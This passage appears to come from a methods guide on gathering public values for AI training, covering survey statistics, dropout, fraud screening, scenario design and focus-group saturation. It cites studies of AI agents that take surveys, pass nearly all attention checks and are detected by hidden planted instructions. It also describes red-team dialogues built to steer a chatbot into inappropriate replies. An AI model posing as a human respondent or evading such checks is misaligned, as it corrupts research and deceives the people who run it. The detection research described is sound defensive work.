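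If an organiser divided 1,002 people, as many as took part in Collective Constitutional AI, into groups of six and found a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. The effective sample would be 668 people, and the margin of error would grow from about 3.1 to 3.8 points. With a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample would be 401 and the margin 4.9 points. Larger groups also reduce precision. At a ρ of 0.1, groups of 12 would lower the effective sample to 477.

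When a sample has both weights and groups, analysts often multiply the two design effects. With the weights from the graduate example, the total is 1.19 × 1.5, or about 1.79, so the 1,002 people count as roughly 560. AAPOR notes that the correction for weights does not cover clustering, so a report that mentions only one design effect may overstate its precision.

Analysts can estimate ρ from the answers. Let W be the average variance inside the groups and B be m times the variance of the group averages. If the groups make no difference, B and W will be about equal. For groups of equal size, ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W). With groups of six, a B of 5 and a W of 3, ρ is 2/20, or 0.1.

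ρ is worth calculating both before and after the discussion. If the organiser assigned people to groups at random, ρ should start near zero, and any clear rise comes from what happened in the groups. If each group came from a single community, as Bergman's did, its members may have been alike from the start.

A low ρ doesn't show that the discussion was fair. A slanted briefing video that persuades every group equally doesn't make the groups differ more from one another, and neither does an assistant that summarises each conversation with the same bias. The formula corrects for influences that vary between groups, so it doesn't correct for these biases.

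### What a few dozen people can show

Focus groups are too small to estimate how common a view is. Even a random sample of 44 people, the size of Bergman's study, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which grows to more than 17 if participants are in groups of about five and ρ is 0.1. A sentence such as "most participants wanted fewer refusals" therefore describes only the participants.

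Focus groups can bring up concerns that the organisers hadn't thought of. If a share p of the population holds a concern, the chance that at least one of n randomly drawn people holds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a concern held by 10% of the public, a group of twelve has about a 72% chance of including someone who holds it.

| Share of the public with the concern | Chance that 12 people include it | Chance that 44 people include it | People needed for a 90% chance |
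|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | Over 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 72% | 99% | 22 |
| 5% | 46% | Just under 90% | 45 |
| 2% | 22% | 59% | 114 |
| 1% | 11% | 36% | 230 |

The formula also shows why researchers recruit from particular communities. If half the members of a group that makes up 1% of the country share a concern, 44 people drawn at random from the whole population would include someone with that concern only about 20% of the time. Twelve people drawn from the group itself would almost certainly include one.

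If no one in a small group has a certain concern, that is only weak evidence that the concern is rare in the population. A concern held by 22% of the population would be absent from about one in 20 random groups of 12. With groups of 44, a concern held by just under 7% of the population would be absent equally often.

These numbers assume that participants are drawn at random and that people who hold a concern voice it. Focus groups are rarely drawn at random. Twelve members of one church or office share many experiences, so they cover fewer concerns than 12 strangers would. People also don't always speak up. If only half of those who hold a concern voice it, a concern held by 10% of people will be voiced by only 5%, and the chance of hearing it in a group of 12 falls from 72% to 46%. People are least likely to mention concerns that embarrass them, such as having relied on a chatbot for company.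 The table therefore gives a best case, so to judge whether they have heard enough, researchers also look for saturation, the point at which further groups bring up nothing new.

### People who left before the end

Many people who start an exercise do not finish it. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on a national discussion of AI in which 1,068 people answered the first survey. Of these, 570 were in the discussion and control groups, and fewer than half of those 570 (271 people) completed the final survey.

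If everyone answered the same questions at the start, the analyst can compare the starting answers of the people who stayed and the people who left. To test whether the share giving a particular answer differs between the groups, the analyst calculates z, the difference between the two shares divided by its standard error, √(p(1 − p)(1/a + 1/b)). Here p is the share in both groups combined, and a and b are the group sizes. Suppose 60% of the 271 stayers and 50% of the 299 leavers supported a proposal at the start. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points and z is 2.4, so the two groups probably differed.

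The bias from dropout equals the share of participants who left multiplied by the gap in initial support between those who stayed and those who left. Here, 52% left and the gap was 10 points, so counting only those who stayed would overstate initial support by about 5 points. Even a gap that is not statistically significant can cause bias. In an exercise of this size, a 7-point gap would not be significant, but it would bias the result by nearly 4 points.

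The test covers only what people thought at the start. Two people may give identical first answers, but one may leave because they found the discussion insulting. Comparing starting answers can't detect this, so organisers should ask people why they left. They can also calculate how much the missing people's answers could change the result. If 60% of the 271 people who stayed support a proposal at the end, support among all 570 could be anywhere from 29% to 81%. A range that wide is rarely useful for setting a rule, but it shows how much the result depends on guesses about the people who left.

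Dropout is a particular problem when it differs between groups. In the Meta forum, 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed its second survey. Chang and colleagues were comparing people willing to spend a weekend in discussions with people willing to fill in another survey. This may partly explain why the two German groups already differed on so many proposals before the discussions.

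### Careless, fraudulent and machine-written answers

Screening starts while answers are still coming in, but it belongs with the later checks because removing people changes the sample. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, a survey on attitudes to science, 4% of respondents failed the first attention check, and 24% of those who reached the second failed it. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The checks mostly removed people who were younger, male and less educated. The analyst therefore has to compare the sample with the population again and recalculate the weights after removing anyone.

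Fraud is a different problem from inattention, because fraudulent respondents may be answering carefully. Volunteer panels pay by the survey, so some people claim whatever traits will qualify them. According to Pew Research Center, bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and errors for these two groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the general population. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes online networks where people trade tips for getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Fraud is especially risky for researchers who use a panel to find members of a small community, since impostors can easily outnumber real members.

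Bogus answers distort estimates of rare views most. If a share b of respondents tick yes or no at random, and a share p of the rest hold a view, the observed share is (1 − b) × p + b/2. With 5% answering at random, a view held by 50% of people shows up as 50%, but a view held by 1% shows up as about 3.5%. One simple way to detect bogus answers is to ask about something that is true of almost nobody. Bailey and Brick cite a survey in which more than 5% of respondents from a volunteer panel said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

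Language models make such tests easier to pass. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) introduces an AI agent that takes surveys on its own. The agent received an age, income and education level, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

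This showed what an agent can do, but not how many are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he treated three different things as one: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person points at a survey, and agents that live undetected in a panel for months. An agent of the third kind would have to build a credible account history while the platform monitors it, and they argue that nobody has shown this happening on a scale that matters. One of the five works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is still sound.

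Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured the threat from AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the real people failed them. The five that worked were a check for unnatural typing, questions that a machine answers too well, two versions of instructions planted in transparent text that only software would read, and a commercial bot filter.

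Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests, which gives the false-alarm rate. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Analysts can correct a platform's failure rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the tests catch every agent, Prolific's 6% becomes (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or 3.7%, and even that could be chance in a sample of 200. Mechanical Turk's rate falls only slightly, to about 40%.

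An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped detection. But each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so anyone using the agent to earn the payments would lose money. The cost would be less of an obstacle to someone who wanted to influence the rules of a widely used chatbot.

An earlier study paid for by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, reports lower rates. It tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected agents at a rate of 1% or less on all of them except Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 11 to 16%. Differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but it also reports Westwood's complaint that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific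 hasn't released the detector. The two studies used different tests, so their rates are hard to compare, but both single out Mechanical Turk.

People who let a chatbot write their answers are harder to count. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasted text in surveys of 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected machine-written answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and their method can't distinguish a person who wants help with grammar from one who has no opinion. They found no suspected cases in the Prolific group that they asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but made the answers worse.

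Researchers can't identify the more convincing fake responses from the text of the answers alone. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that software for detecting machine-written text easily spotted simple uses of AI, but did little better than guessing against agents that played a consistent character. Combining clues from a respondent's behaviour worked better. A 2025 review, *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, concluded that checks of IP addresses, completion times and hidden questions no longer work. Detection methods go out of date quickly, so researchers need to test theirs on known humans and current AI agents before each exercise.

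Written reasons are the most valuable part of the data on people's values, but they are also the easiest to produce with a chatbot, so a developer could end up training a model on opinions that another model wrote. The risk is greater when the questions are about AI itself. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the flagged respondents rated it 2.5 on average and the others 1.0. Some of the flagged answers may have come from real people who see nothing wrong with using AI, so deleting them could remove a genuine point of view along with the unreliable answers. Analysts should therefore report the results both with and without them.

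### Why margins of error do not strictly apply to volunteers

The margin of error assumes a random draw, in which everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Nobody knows those chances for a volunteer panel, and for many people the chance is zero. Brick notes that about 5% of American adults don't use the internet and that many more would never join a panel. Gallup advises against using such panels for subjects closely tied to internet access, and AI fits that description fairly well.

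Pollsters have argued for years about whether to report margins of error for volunteer panels. AAPOR's 2010 report on online panels observed that researchers who work with such panels generally agree that the panels have significant biases. At AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer, who was sceptical of the panels, pointed out that the association has called margins of error for such samples misleading. AAPOR softened its rule in 2015. Researchers may now publish a measure of precision if they describe the model behind it, state its assumptions and say whether they tested them. They may also decline to give one.

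Bailey replies that no modern poll is a random sample. Some well-known American political polls get answers from only 1 or 2% of the people they contact, so they too depend on the assumption that those who answer resemble those who don't. He prefers a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that holds for any sample. The error equals r × √((N − n)/n) × s, where N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, s is the standard deviation of the answers, and r is the correlation between taking part and holding the view. For 1,000 participants from a population of 260 million adults and an evenly split question, a correlation of 0.0002 produces an error of 5 percentage points.

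For a given correlation, the error grows with the population. But the correlation can also differ between countries, so volunteers from a large country aren't always less trustworthy than volunteers from a small one. If, say, graduates are twice as likely as others to join in both countries, the correlation is smaller in the larger country and the error is the same. The error is greater in the larger country when panels fill up with the keenest people available, because a larger country has keener people.

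Bailey nevertheless sees an advantage in contacting people at random, even if few reply, because the respondents are then the most willing of a few thousand people instead of the most willing of millions. This favours recruiting by random invitation, as citizens' assemblies do, over advertising for volunteers. The evidence mostly supports him. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on a survey of 29,937 American adults through three panels of each kind.

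A volunteer sample is better than no evidence, and it is good enough for some purposes. If 85% of a well-checked panel want a chatbot to admit when it is unsure, an error of 6 or even 10 points would not change the conclusion that most people want this. But if 53% want it to refuse a certain kind of request, the sample can't show which side has the majority, even if the calculated margin of error is small.

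### What a report should disclose

Outsiders can repeat most of these checks if the organisers publish enough detail. *AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements*, a template for journal articles, covers focus groups as well as surveys. Adapted to the collection of values for AI training, and with the checks above added, it gives the following list:

- the target population, and the people whom the recruitment method could not reach
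- how recruiters found participants, what they paid, and which screening questions, quotas and languages they used
- how many people the organisers invited, and how many agreed, attended and finished
- the make-up of the sample next to that of the population, including traits without quotas and at least one attitude from a benchmark survey
- the variables used for weighting, the source of the population figures, the effective sample size and the unweighted number of people behind each result
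- the size of the discussion groups, how organisers assigned people to them, and ρ for the main questions
- the starting answers of people who left, next to those of people who stayed
- the rules for removing answers, how many answers each rule removed, and the main results with and without them
- a margin of error with its assumptions and any test of them, or a plain statement that the organisers did not estimate one
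- the exact wording of questions, scenarios, briefing materials and moderators' scripts
- the dates, the sponsor, and who carried out the work

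## Writing the scenarios that participants judge

Many organisers show participants scenarios instead of asking them directly for principles, because a principle such as "be as harmless as possible" leaves hard questions open. For example, in Case Law for AI Policy, another of the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023, a University of Washington team asks what "harmless" would mean in online therapy, and whether one answer could be legal for some users and illegal for others. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) notes that hospital staff also discuss ethical problems through particular cases.

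Some experimental evidence suggests that concrete cases help. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), students in two university classes wrote rules for using AI in their coursework. In each class, a random half could only write, edit and discuss rules. The other half could also write cases, label whether a rule would allow each case, and vote separately on whether the case should be allowed. A rule needs rewording if it permits a case that most students vote against, while a split vote means the students disagree about the case itself.

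In one class, 74% of the rules written with cases won majority support, compared with 23% of those written without them. In the second class, the figures were 73% and 37%. Only 68 students took part. Those with cases also had an AI assistant to help with drafting, so the cases may not explain the whole difference. Students from outside the classes didn't rate the rules written with cases significantly better than the others. One instructor found them more nuanced but also repetitive.

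### Whoever picks the scenarios sets the agenda

Participants who see ten dialogues about stereotypes will mostly talk about stereotypes. In the focus groups that Bergman and colleagues held, nobody raised human rights or the long-term dangers of AI, although some developers' rulesets cover both. The researchers suggest that their participants' priorities may reflect a history of being ignored or disbelieved. The choice of scenarios probably explains part of the difference too, because all the dialogues were based on themes of hateful or toxic speech. The scenarios may also have contributed to the groups' strong emphasis on impartiality, since dialogues that hint at prejudice tend to prompt complaints about bias.

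OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received. Its participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could say whether a chatbot should write erotica without having to consider children's safety. Some harms are invisible in a single exchange, such as those that may come from sending a million persuasive political messages tailored to their readers.

Expert participants can face the same constraint. *PolicyPad* (2025) reports on 15 weeks of observing workshops where experts helped design rules for language models, but OpenAI researchers or a collaborator set the agendas. Moats and Ganguly object that most of the teams OpenAI funded asked the public for solutions, in the form of how AI should behave, rather than asking what problems it causes. For example, a teacher who thinks chatbots have no place in her school can't express that by ranking four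 chatbot answers.

### How Bergman's team produced its dialogues

Bergman and colleagues wanted dialogues in which a chatbot might wrong members of a community without openly abusing them. To limit the influence of their own assumptions, they recruited four experts for each community, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers. The experts listed themes and examples of harmful speech, such as calling Latina/o/x people in the United States "illegals".

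The researchers turned each theme into an instruction for a language model. The instruction explained the task, gave two or three sample conversations in which a hostile user steered a chatbot into an inappropriate reply, and introduced a new conversation on the theme. The model then wrote both sides of the new conversation. This is a form of automated red teaming, which uses one chatbot to find weaknesses in another. Most instructions included phrases such as "subtly imply" or "well-meaning but" because the researchers wanted doubtful cases rather than crude insults.

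The model produced hundreds of dialogues per theme. The researchers read them in random order until they had at least one suitable dialogue for each theme, which gave them 6 to 10 per session. They rejected plainly fine dialogues because these would have wasted participants' time, and plainly toxic ones because these would have distressed people for no benefit. They also shortened some dialogues, merged others and toned down the harshest wording. In each community's first session, the moderator asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session.

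Borderline dialogues are useful because they show where participants draw the line. But the researchers had to guess which dialogues participants would find borderline. The guess can be checked against the ratings participants gave before the discussion. If everyone rates a dialogue 1 or 2 out of 7, it wasn't borderline for them. Dialogues chosen for being borderline also can't show how often a chatbot offends people in ordinary use.

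### What makes the scholarship dialogue productive

In one dialogue from the Southeast Asian groups, a user asks what a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley costs, and the chatbot gives figures for the course and living expenses. The user mentions coming from a rural part of Southeast Asia and asks about a scholarship. The chatbot replies that the user would probably qualify. When the user adds that they have a computer science degree and five years' experience as a software engineer, the chatbot now says they would not qualify, because someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged".

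The chatbot is never openly rude, so participants had to work out what, if anything, was wrong. One clue is that it changes its answer. It first seems to treat a rural Southeast Asian background as a sign of disadvantage, then treats a job as proof that the disadvantage is over. One comment was that the chatbot should have said it couldn't decide and sent the user to someone who could, which suggests a rule about the limits of its knowledge. Another was that it might discourage someone already held back by cost, which suggests a rule about giving advice carefully.

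A low rating for this dialogue is hard to interpret because it could mean that the chatbot got the scholarship rules wrong, stereotyped the user or gave advice it wasn't qualified to give. Participants can't tell from the dialogue whether the five-year limit exists, and some might accept the answer if it does. The only source the chatbot cites is a blank placeholder. Participants repeatedly complained that answers lacked links to sources. They may well want links from any chatbot, but dialogues like this one prompted the complaint.

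### Four answers to each prompt

Bergman's participants judged one reply at a time, whereas OpenAI's ranked four answers to each prompt. The prompts were artificial user messages on subjects where people could reasonably disagree with OpenAI's rules, such as fairness, political opinion and erotica. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model first listed different views of the ideal answer, then wrote an answer to fit each view. According to OpenAI's earlier account, participants saw three of these answers and one ordinary answer from its model GPT-4o, but *CoVal* describes a random draw of four.

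In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A chatbot could refuse, warn about the law, challenge the stereotype or help as far as the law allows. Participants who rank these answers must choose between aims that may all sound reasonable in the abstract, such as respecting the user's request and opposing discrimination.

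This design also covers far more scenarios than a focus group can. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, each judged by about 17 participants. But a ranking doesn't show whether the four answers were good or bad, and the range of opinion depends on which views the model generates. That dependence matters for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, especially since few of its roughly 17 judges are likely to have known the place.

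OpenAI asked participants to rate six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 to learn the reasons behind the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these criteria may anchor people's answers or miss what matters to them. Participants could also write their own criteria, but only the person who wrote a criterion saw and rated it. A concern that most participants would have shared can therefore look like one person's. A second round in which others rate the written criteria would show which concerns are widely shared.

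### Changing one feature at a time

The Case Law team tries to find out which facts change people's judgements. The team began with 33 legal questions, many from an advice forum on Reddit (Feng, Chen and colleagues, *Case Repositories*, 2023). Twenty legal experts then discussed which of five kinds of answer would suit each question: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice with facts, or a follow-up question.

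The experts also named the facts their choices depended on. For a mobile-game company that sells its users' data, these included where the company operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, then rewrote the question with one of these facts changed. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of answer is.

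This can isolate a value, as in a simplified version of another of the team's cases, where a guest won't leave an apartment. Suppose the chatbot always advises the user to put the guest's belongings outside and change the locks, and two participants rate that advice from 1 to 7.

| Version of the case | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A man has stayed three weeks too long | 5 | 5 |
| The same, in a state where the law now treats him as a tenant | 2 | 5 |
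| The same as the original, but his young daughter is with him | 5 | 2 |
| The same as the original, but he has hit the user | 6 | 6 |
| The same as the original, but the guest is a woman | 5 | 5 |

If Ana and Ben rated only the original case, they would seem to agree completely. The variations show that Ana objects when the advice becomes illegal, and Ben objects when it would put a child on the street. Violence makes both of them slightly more willing to lock the guest out, and the guest's sex makes no difference to either. The ratings identify only which facts matter to Ana and Ben, so their values are still partly a guess. Ana may respect the law, or she may just worry that the user will be sued, so the organiser has to ask her.

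Changing one feature at a time also misses combinations. For example, Ben might accept the lockout despite the daughter if the guest had been violent. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions instead of five. Showing all the versions to the same person reveals what the organiser is testing. Giving each version to a different random group avoids this but requires more participants.

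The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, and language models tend to change too much when they rewrite a scenario. In the mobile-game example, the original company had "millions of users". GPT-4 changed this to "a wide user base" in one version and "a large footprint" in another, and also changed the final question. Any difference in ratings could come from these changes. A fixed text with one replaceable phrase reads less naturally, but its ratings are easier to interpret.

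Feng and colleagues consider a case weak if people have no firm view of it, because a model that relies on past decisions needs clear ones to follow. Bergman's team wanted cases for focus groups, so it looked for doubtful ones, which give people plenty to discuss.

### Scenarios from one culture

The Case Law experts worked in the United States and Britain or were law students in the United States. Feng and colleagues note that case law itself belongs mainly to Western legal systems. The experts' profession can introduce a similar bias. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, observe that developers concerned about psychological harm have brought in mental-health professionals to test their models, although most people in the world turn to other kinds of community support in a crisis. If a psychologist writes the scenario, "see a therapist" may be the good answer in every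 version, and participants who would go to their imam can then only choose between ways of recommending a therapist.

Signs of this problem are that participants say nobody they know would send such a message, keep asking for explanations, or give every answer a similar middling score.

Adding local names and festivals is not enough to adapt a scenario to another culture. Moats and Ganguly had ChatGPT adapt a grammar question for teachers in Kolkata, and it replaced a sentence about a quick brown fox with one about Durga Puja, a festival celebrated there. The teachers laughed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the new sentence had charmed them or they were amused by how clumsy it was. The teachers raised a more serious concern, about predictable quizzes, after they had chosen a task for the chatbot themselves.

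Local authors can start from situations like these instead of adapting foreign ones. But a priest and a city lawyer from the same country may write very different scenarios, so organisers need several authors with different backgrounds.

### Options that leave out what people want

The best-known example comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment published in 2018 that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill if it could not save everyone. The results suggested that people wanted cars to spare women over men and the young over the old. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that the format produced this apparent preference for unequal treatment, because participants had to choose one side. Many people prefer to treat everyone equally when that is an option.

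The wording of an added option also affects how many people choose it. When a second study described equal treatment in less attractive terms, the share of participants who chose it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Paulo and Bigman also point out that "equal" treatment can mean different things. One person might want the car to choose at random, while another might want it to stay in its lane whoever is ahead.

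An answer that participants want may be missing if their comments describe one unlike any on offer, or if they rank an answer first but rate it as unacceptable. To detect this, organisers can ask participants to rate the answers as well as rank them, include a "none of these" option, and invite participants to write the reply they wanted. Bergman's team recorded suggestions for better replies during its discussions.

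### Unclear facts that look like a clash of values

Two people may rate the same answer differently because they imagine different facts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the Case Law experts discussing what would have changed their preferred answer, such as learning that many of the users were minors. If a scenario doesn't give the users' age, one participant may picture adults and another children. They can then think they disagree about values when they have only assumed different ages.

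Letting people answer with a range can help show whether a scenario lacks detail. If two participants both rate an answer 2 to 6 out of 7, neither is sure, and the scenario probably needs more detail. If one rates it 1 to 2 and the other 6 to 7, both are sure and they disagree. The average is 4 in both cases, so an organiser who looks only at averages can't tell them apart.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a different remedy for each of these two problems, using ratings of word similarity and of the toxicity of online comments. Adding context reduced uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% for words and 26% for comments. Guidelines drawn from a discussion reduced disagreement about the most disputed tenth by 22% for words and 11% for comments. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% for words and 4% for comments. Extra context can give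 people more to disagree about, so organisers should add it only where participants are unsure.

### Pilots and scenarios from participants

A pilot can catch many of these faults before they spoil a whole session. Organisers can show draft scenarios to a few people from each group they plan to recruit and ask what is happening, what else they would need to know, what they would want the chatbot to say and whether they can imagine sending such a message. If people give different accounts of what is happening, the text is unclear.

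A pilot is less useful for finding subjects that the organisers never considered, because people mostly comment on what is in front of them. It helps to ask what is missing, as Bergman's team did, but the researchers still wrote and chose the next dialogues. Kuo's students had more control because they could add a case at any time and have others vote on it. However, participants who write their own scenarios need some experience of chatbots and may produce several versions of the same complaint.

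Scenarios from participants also make groups harder to compare, because a difference in ratings may come from the scenarios rather than the people. Organisers can give every group the same core set and use the rest of each session for cases that the group's members bring. They can also publish all the drafts, with the reason for each rejection, so that outsiders can see which subjects the organisers excluded.

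## Running focus groups in rounds

In a focus group, a moderator leads a few people through a discussion of prepared material. Researchers use focus groups to learn why people gave their ratings and how well their reasons hold up when others respond. Bergman and colleagues held eight online focus groups, two for each of their four communities, and described the procedure in enough detail for others to copy most of it.

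### A session from start to finish

Before the discussion, participants spent about half an hour on a survey. It introduced chatbots and the study's goals, then presented six to nine dialogues. Participants rated the chatbot's behaviour in each on a 7-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and wrote down their reasons. They could skip any dialogue. The survey recorded each person's view before the group could influence it.

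Four to six people then joined a 90-minute video call. They could see one another but went by two letters instead of their names. The professional moderator knew about language models and had helped write the discussion guide. A researcher listened in, hidden from the participants' screens, to help with questions the moderator couldn't answer.

For each dialogue, the moderator asked participants what they thought, why they had answered the survey as they did, and whether the others' comments had prompted further thoughts. Participants did not have to agree. They then rated the dialogue again, without seeing one another's ratings. The session ended with a "cool down", in which they reflected on the discussion and the process. Afterwards, the researchers sent an optional feedback survey.

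On this schedule, a group with eight dialogues that spends 15 minutes on the opening and closing has about nine minutes per dialogue, or less than two minutes for each of five people. That is enough time to give a reason and answer someone else's, but not to work through a serious disagreement. Organisers who want more argument could have the group discuss four dialogues and leave the rest to the survey.

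The article's main text does not report how the ratings changed between the survey and the discussion. The rules came from what people said, so the main text doesn't show whether the discussions changed anyone's mind. Organisers should publish each person's two ratings, because averages can hide individual changes. If two people go from 2 to 4 and two others go from 6 to 4, the average stays at 4 even though the disagreement has disappeared. Showing that the discussion caused such a change would also require a control group.

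### What made the process iterative

In each community's first session, the moderator asked what the themes had missed, and that session shaped the dialogues for the second. This gave the second session better scenarios, but different people attended it, so no one could reconsider an earlier view.

The question let participants fill gaps in the experts' list of themes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes such a gap in a project where non-experts gave input on guidelines for AI. They wanted legal counsel to take priority over parole officers, a need that the organisation thinks outside experts were unlikely to identify.

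Bergman's second sessions did not reserve time to ask what the revised dialogues still lacked, so the researchers had no systematic way to find out. It is also hard to compare the first and second sessions, because a concern that came up only in the second could be due to the new dialogues or the new people. Organisers can make the cause easier to judge by using a few of the same dialogues in every session.

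More rounds could follow the plan in *The Flourishing Child*, a protocol for testing a digital programme on early childhood. The researchers will hold two focus groups, check whether the questions bring out relevant answers, revise them if necessary, and hold two more. An organiser collecting values could test scenarios in the same way and repeat the cycle until participants have little to add.

### Taking draft rules back to participants

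In Bergman's study, outside experts checked whether each rule drawn from the discussions was clear and faithful to the original remarks. The participants never reviewed the rules. Experts can catch a misquotation, but the speaker is better placed to notice when a correctly quoted remark has become a rule they don't want.

Suppose a participant calls a reply judgmental, and the researchers draft the rule "The chatbot should not judge the user." At a later session, the moderator could show participants a reply that warns a user that a plan is illegal, then ask whether the rule forbids this warning and whether it should. If participants think the rule forbids the warning but want the chatbot to give it, the rule is too broad. They might not notice this if the moderator only asks whether they like the wording.

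When participants vote on a rule's wording, they also judge both what they want the chatbot to achieve and whether they expect the rule to achieve it. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) separate these judgements by first establishing objectives that match the public's will and then creating rules to meet them. Focus group participants could similarly confirm the aim and judge sample replies, leaving the exact wording to the researchers.

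The original participants can best judge whether a rule reflects what they meant, but a thorough organiser would also ask people from the same community who weren't in the discussion whether the rule makes sense to them. Some original participants won't return, and those who do will probably be the ones who enjoyed the first session.

People may also approve a tidy draft rule out of politeness. If everyone accepts every rule without changes, that is a warning sign. Organisers can test for this by telling participants that some drafts contain mistakes, then including a few that reverse what the group said. If the group approves these too, its approval of the other drafts is weak evidence that it agrees with them.

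### Deciding when to stop

Researchers commonly say they stop at saturation, when further groups bring up no new themes. But when Carlsen and Glenton (2011) examined 220 focus-group studies in *What about N?*, they found that 183 did not explain their number of groups, while 28 cited saturation.

Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017), in *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, measured how quickly new themes run out. They analysed 40 focus groups in which African American men in Durham, North Carolina, discussed seeking health care. The first group produced 64% of the themes, the first three produced 84%, and the first six produced 90%. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the groups. Three groups were also enough to find the most common themes.

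Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, used ten focus groups with South Asian adults in Atlanta, held to help design a diabetes prevention programme. They recorded when each of 50 codes, or labels for an issue, first appeared. Questions in the discussion guide produced 21 of the codes, and the other 29 came from issues participants raised themselves. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers only those 29.

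| Focus group | New codes | Share of all codes found so far | Share of participants' own codes found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60% | 38% |
| 2 | 12 | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 3 | 94% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 96% | 93% |
| 6 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 7–10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The first group's share is high largely because the researchers decided what to ask. The last column is more useful to organisers who hold focus groups to discover concerns they hadn't thought of.

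Hennink and colleagues concluded that four groups were enough to reach "code saturation", when researchers have identified the range of issues. It took more groups to reach "meaning saturation", when further groups add nothing to the understanding of an issue. The team traced a selection of codes through all ten groups. The code for food taste was complete after two groups because people kept repeating that healthy food wasn't tasty. The code for success at work appeared in the first group but gained new aspects in the fourth and sixth.

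Codes for feelings, judgements and other abstract matters needed at least five groups to reach meaning saturation, and the code for cultural expectations never reached it. This is a problem for researchers who collect values, because fairness and respect are more like cultural expectations than like the taste of food. Two groups may be enough to learn that people want a chatbot to be respectful, but too few to learn much about what they count as respect.

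Organisers should choose a stopping rule before they begin, so that they don't declare saturation just because they have run out of money. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule for individual interviews in which researchers analyse an initial batch of, say, ten, then continue until a set number in a row, such as three, produce nothing new. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of health priorities, sets a minimum of five interviews per subgroup and a check after every two more.

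The choice of stopping rule can make a large difference. If Hennink's team had stopped after two consecutive groups without a new code, it would have run eight groups. If it had stopped once a group added less than 5% to the existing codes, it would have run only three, because the third group added two codes to the previous 42. The team would then have missed six of the 50 codes.

The counts also depend on the analyst. An analyst who treats "rude" and "condescending" as separate themes will keep finding new ones for longer than one who combines them. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject attempts to turn saturation into concrete guidance on how many interviews or focus groups to run for thematic analysis, a common way of finding patterns in what people say. Their scepticism is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, but it doesn't give funders or organisers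 another way to set a budget. Publishing the number of new themes from each group at least lets outsiders see whether the last groups were still adding much.

When organisers revise scenarios between rounds, they need to count new themes separately for the old and new scenarios. Otherwise, a new subject can make the earlier discussions look incomplete. They should also check whether the draft rules are still changing. If a round leads to major changes in the rules, that is a reason to continue, even if it raised no new concerns.

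### Are two groups per community enough?

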